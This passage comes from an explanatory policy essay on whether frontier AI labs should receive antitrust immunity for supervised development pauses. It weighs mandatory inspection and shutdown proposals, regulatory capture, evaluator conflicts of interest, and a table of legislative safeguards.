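A statute could instead require every frontier lab to admit inspectors, or to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. It would apply to Elm and also to labs that never coordinate with anyone. Felstead calls a statutory duty to stop the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem but the least likely in the near term.

Amodei's own proposals have moved in this direction. In November he called for a law letting regulators block the release, training or internal use of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Diario TI, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He would also make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. In his essay, he leaves the capability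 thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values for them.

Members of Congress have proposed several mandatory schemes:

- The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act required audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- Senator Mark Warner's bill would set up testing before deployment, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe both bills.
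- Representative Pramila Jayapal would make AI companies obtain a public charter, as some banks do, and renew it every ten years. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her proposal is an outline, not yet a bill.
- Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

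Some labs support mandatory oversight without asking for antitrust immunity in return. OpenAI backs the framework behind the FRONTIER Act and is open to a Senate proposal for federal testing, according to Asianet Newsable. This weakens the case for offering labs immunity in exchange for their support. However, the original House proposal offered them something else they wanted by replacing the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, as Saxena reports. The newer version would displace only weaker state laws, so labs may become less enthusiastic.

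The federal government can already restrict labs without their consent in some circumstances. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public use, then lifted the controls 18 days later. Members of Congress questioned the legal basis, and a company sued. Officials have considerable power over who can use a model, but export controls are a clumsy substitute for inspecting how a lab builds one.

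A supervised agreement still has some advantages over a legal duty. The labs can propose detailed terms for a danger that legislators did not foresee, and they are less likely to fight an inspection they have accepted. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show guest records to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. Officials have more freedom to inspect a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but AI has no comparable history of regulation. A mandatory scheme would therefore probably need to require a warrant or give labs a quick way to challenge a demand. A lab that had agreed to give access in exchange for immunity would have weaker grounds to object.

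A legislature would have to pass a law either to grant immunity or to require inspections, so immunity is not obviously faster to obtain. The legislature could also do both, by requiring every frontier lab to keep records and admit inspectors, and letting labs apply for immunity if they want to pause together. Officials would then know what Elm was doing even if Elm stayed out of the pause. They would also have inspected Alder before it asked for approval, so they would not depend entirely on evidence that Alder selected. But if inspection were mandatory, the government would no longer need to offer immunity in exchange for it, and immunity would only make certain agreements possible.

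### Protection for incumbents

Critics from different backgrounds think the labs want protection from competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion at Georgetown University, said companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly, according to Clubic. He calls the request for an exemption an electoral ploy and a pretext for building a cartel.

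A pause among the leading labs does not by itself keep competitors out. Cohere could continue training while Alder paused, and might gain customers. The danger to Cohere is greater if the leaders use protected meetings to design a safety test that the government then makes compulsory. A test that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion, and 40 per cent from one with $50 million.

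Amodei would limit his proposed law to frontier companies, which would spare most small developers. But a fast-growing challenger would face the full cost just as it started to threaten the leaders. A legislature could reduce this problem by having public officials write the test and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

Sacks's objection is harder to answer. Even if no challenger suffers, a pause lets the leading labs stop racing each other, and they may save money while customers wait. Supervision can't remove this benefit, because it comes from the delay. An official can only decide whether the reduction in risk justifies it. The labs may also have a better motive than Sacks suggests. Roger Alford, the former antitrust official, says they want an exemption because they do not want to hold back alone while their rivals race ahead.

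The subscribers in *Buist* agree that AI development should slow for safety, but say that a private pact "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Supervision would partly answer this complaint by making a public official responsible for the decision, but it would not make any lab pay for harm its own models cause. Amodei's November proposals would keep labs liable for that harm, and a legislature could do the same by limiting the immunity to antitrust claims.

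### Capture and the wrong kind of supervisor

Regulators can come to serve the companies they regulate. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. An AI office would be vulnerable because it would rely on the labs for information and probably hire from them. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration has considered a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could recruit experts more easily than a government department, but the labs might also have more influence over it.

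Evaluators may have conflicts of interest too. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also objects to METR, a research group that tests AI models and investigated the July incident. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. None of this shows that either evaluator has been lenient, but an office that relied on evaluators for a decision worth millions of dollars should choose and pay them itself, with money it collects from all the labs.

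Other critics fear a supervisor who cares more about speed than safety. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, called it "a blessing" that labs' models overtake one another every week. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". An official with these views might reject every pause, and the labs would have opened their records and received nothing in return. But the administration's actions have been less consistent than its statements. In June it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. It seems willing to hold back a particular model but not to endorse a general slowdown.

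A direct duty to stop would have the same weakness if the same official enforced it. Congress could reduce the official's discretion by writing the threshold into law, but would then have to update it as models and tests changed. A state office would be more independent of the White House, though its approval would give the labs narrower protection.

### How far safeguards would help

A legislature could add five safeguards to the trade. None of them meets all three objections.

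| Safeguard | Protection for incumbents | Capture by the labs | A supervisor who prefers speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity only for specified dangers | Keeps ordinary business deals out | Little help, since a friendly official can read the list broadly | No help |
| A right for outsiders to be heard | Lets smaller developers challenge unfair tests | Gives the official evidence from people other than the labs | Puts evidence of danger on record |
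| Published reasons | Shows who gains from a decision | Makes a habit of easy approval visible | Helps only if refusals also need reasons |
| A ban on agreeing prices or customer terms | Stops the most obvious abuse | Little help | No help |
| Automatic expiry | Limits how long the leaders can stop competing | Prevents the labs from benefiting from official inaction | Makes the problem worse |

The immunity's subject matter is difficult to define narrowly. The Senate amendment in the Congressional Record covers AI that substantially helps to improve other AI in a way that creates a "reasonable risk" of a listed harm. Because AI already helps build the next models, labs could describe almost any slowdown as a response to this danger. A statute could narrow the immunity by requiring a specific event, such as Alder's failed cyberattack test.

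Outsiders can comment usefully only if they know what the labs propose, but criminals might use a full account of the failed test to exploit the model. The office could publish a summary and show the details to a few independent experts who are bound to keep them confidential. It should also consider what each outsider has to gain. Elm might gain from a long pause by its competitors, so its support would be weak evidence that the pause was necessary.

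Publishing its reasons would raise the same security problem, but the office could leave out technical details and still explain why it chose 60 days instead of 30. It could also publish how often it approves, shortens and rejects proposals. If it approved 20 proposals in a row without changes, legislators would have good reason to investigate.

A delay could cost customers money even if the labs obeyed a ban on discussing prices. Suppose Alder charges $20 a month for its current model and plans to cut the price to $12 when it releases the successor in April. If the pause moves the release to June, each subscriber pays an extra $16. The official would have to count this as a cost of the pause or require a temporary price cut as a condition of approval.

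Automatic expiry protects the public from an approval that stays in force because officials forgot about it, but it also lets an official who opposes a pause end it by ignoring a renewal request. The statute could require a written decision within ten days and let the labs or members of the public sue to enforce the deadline. The court could order the official to decide but would rarely order approval.
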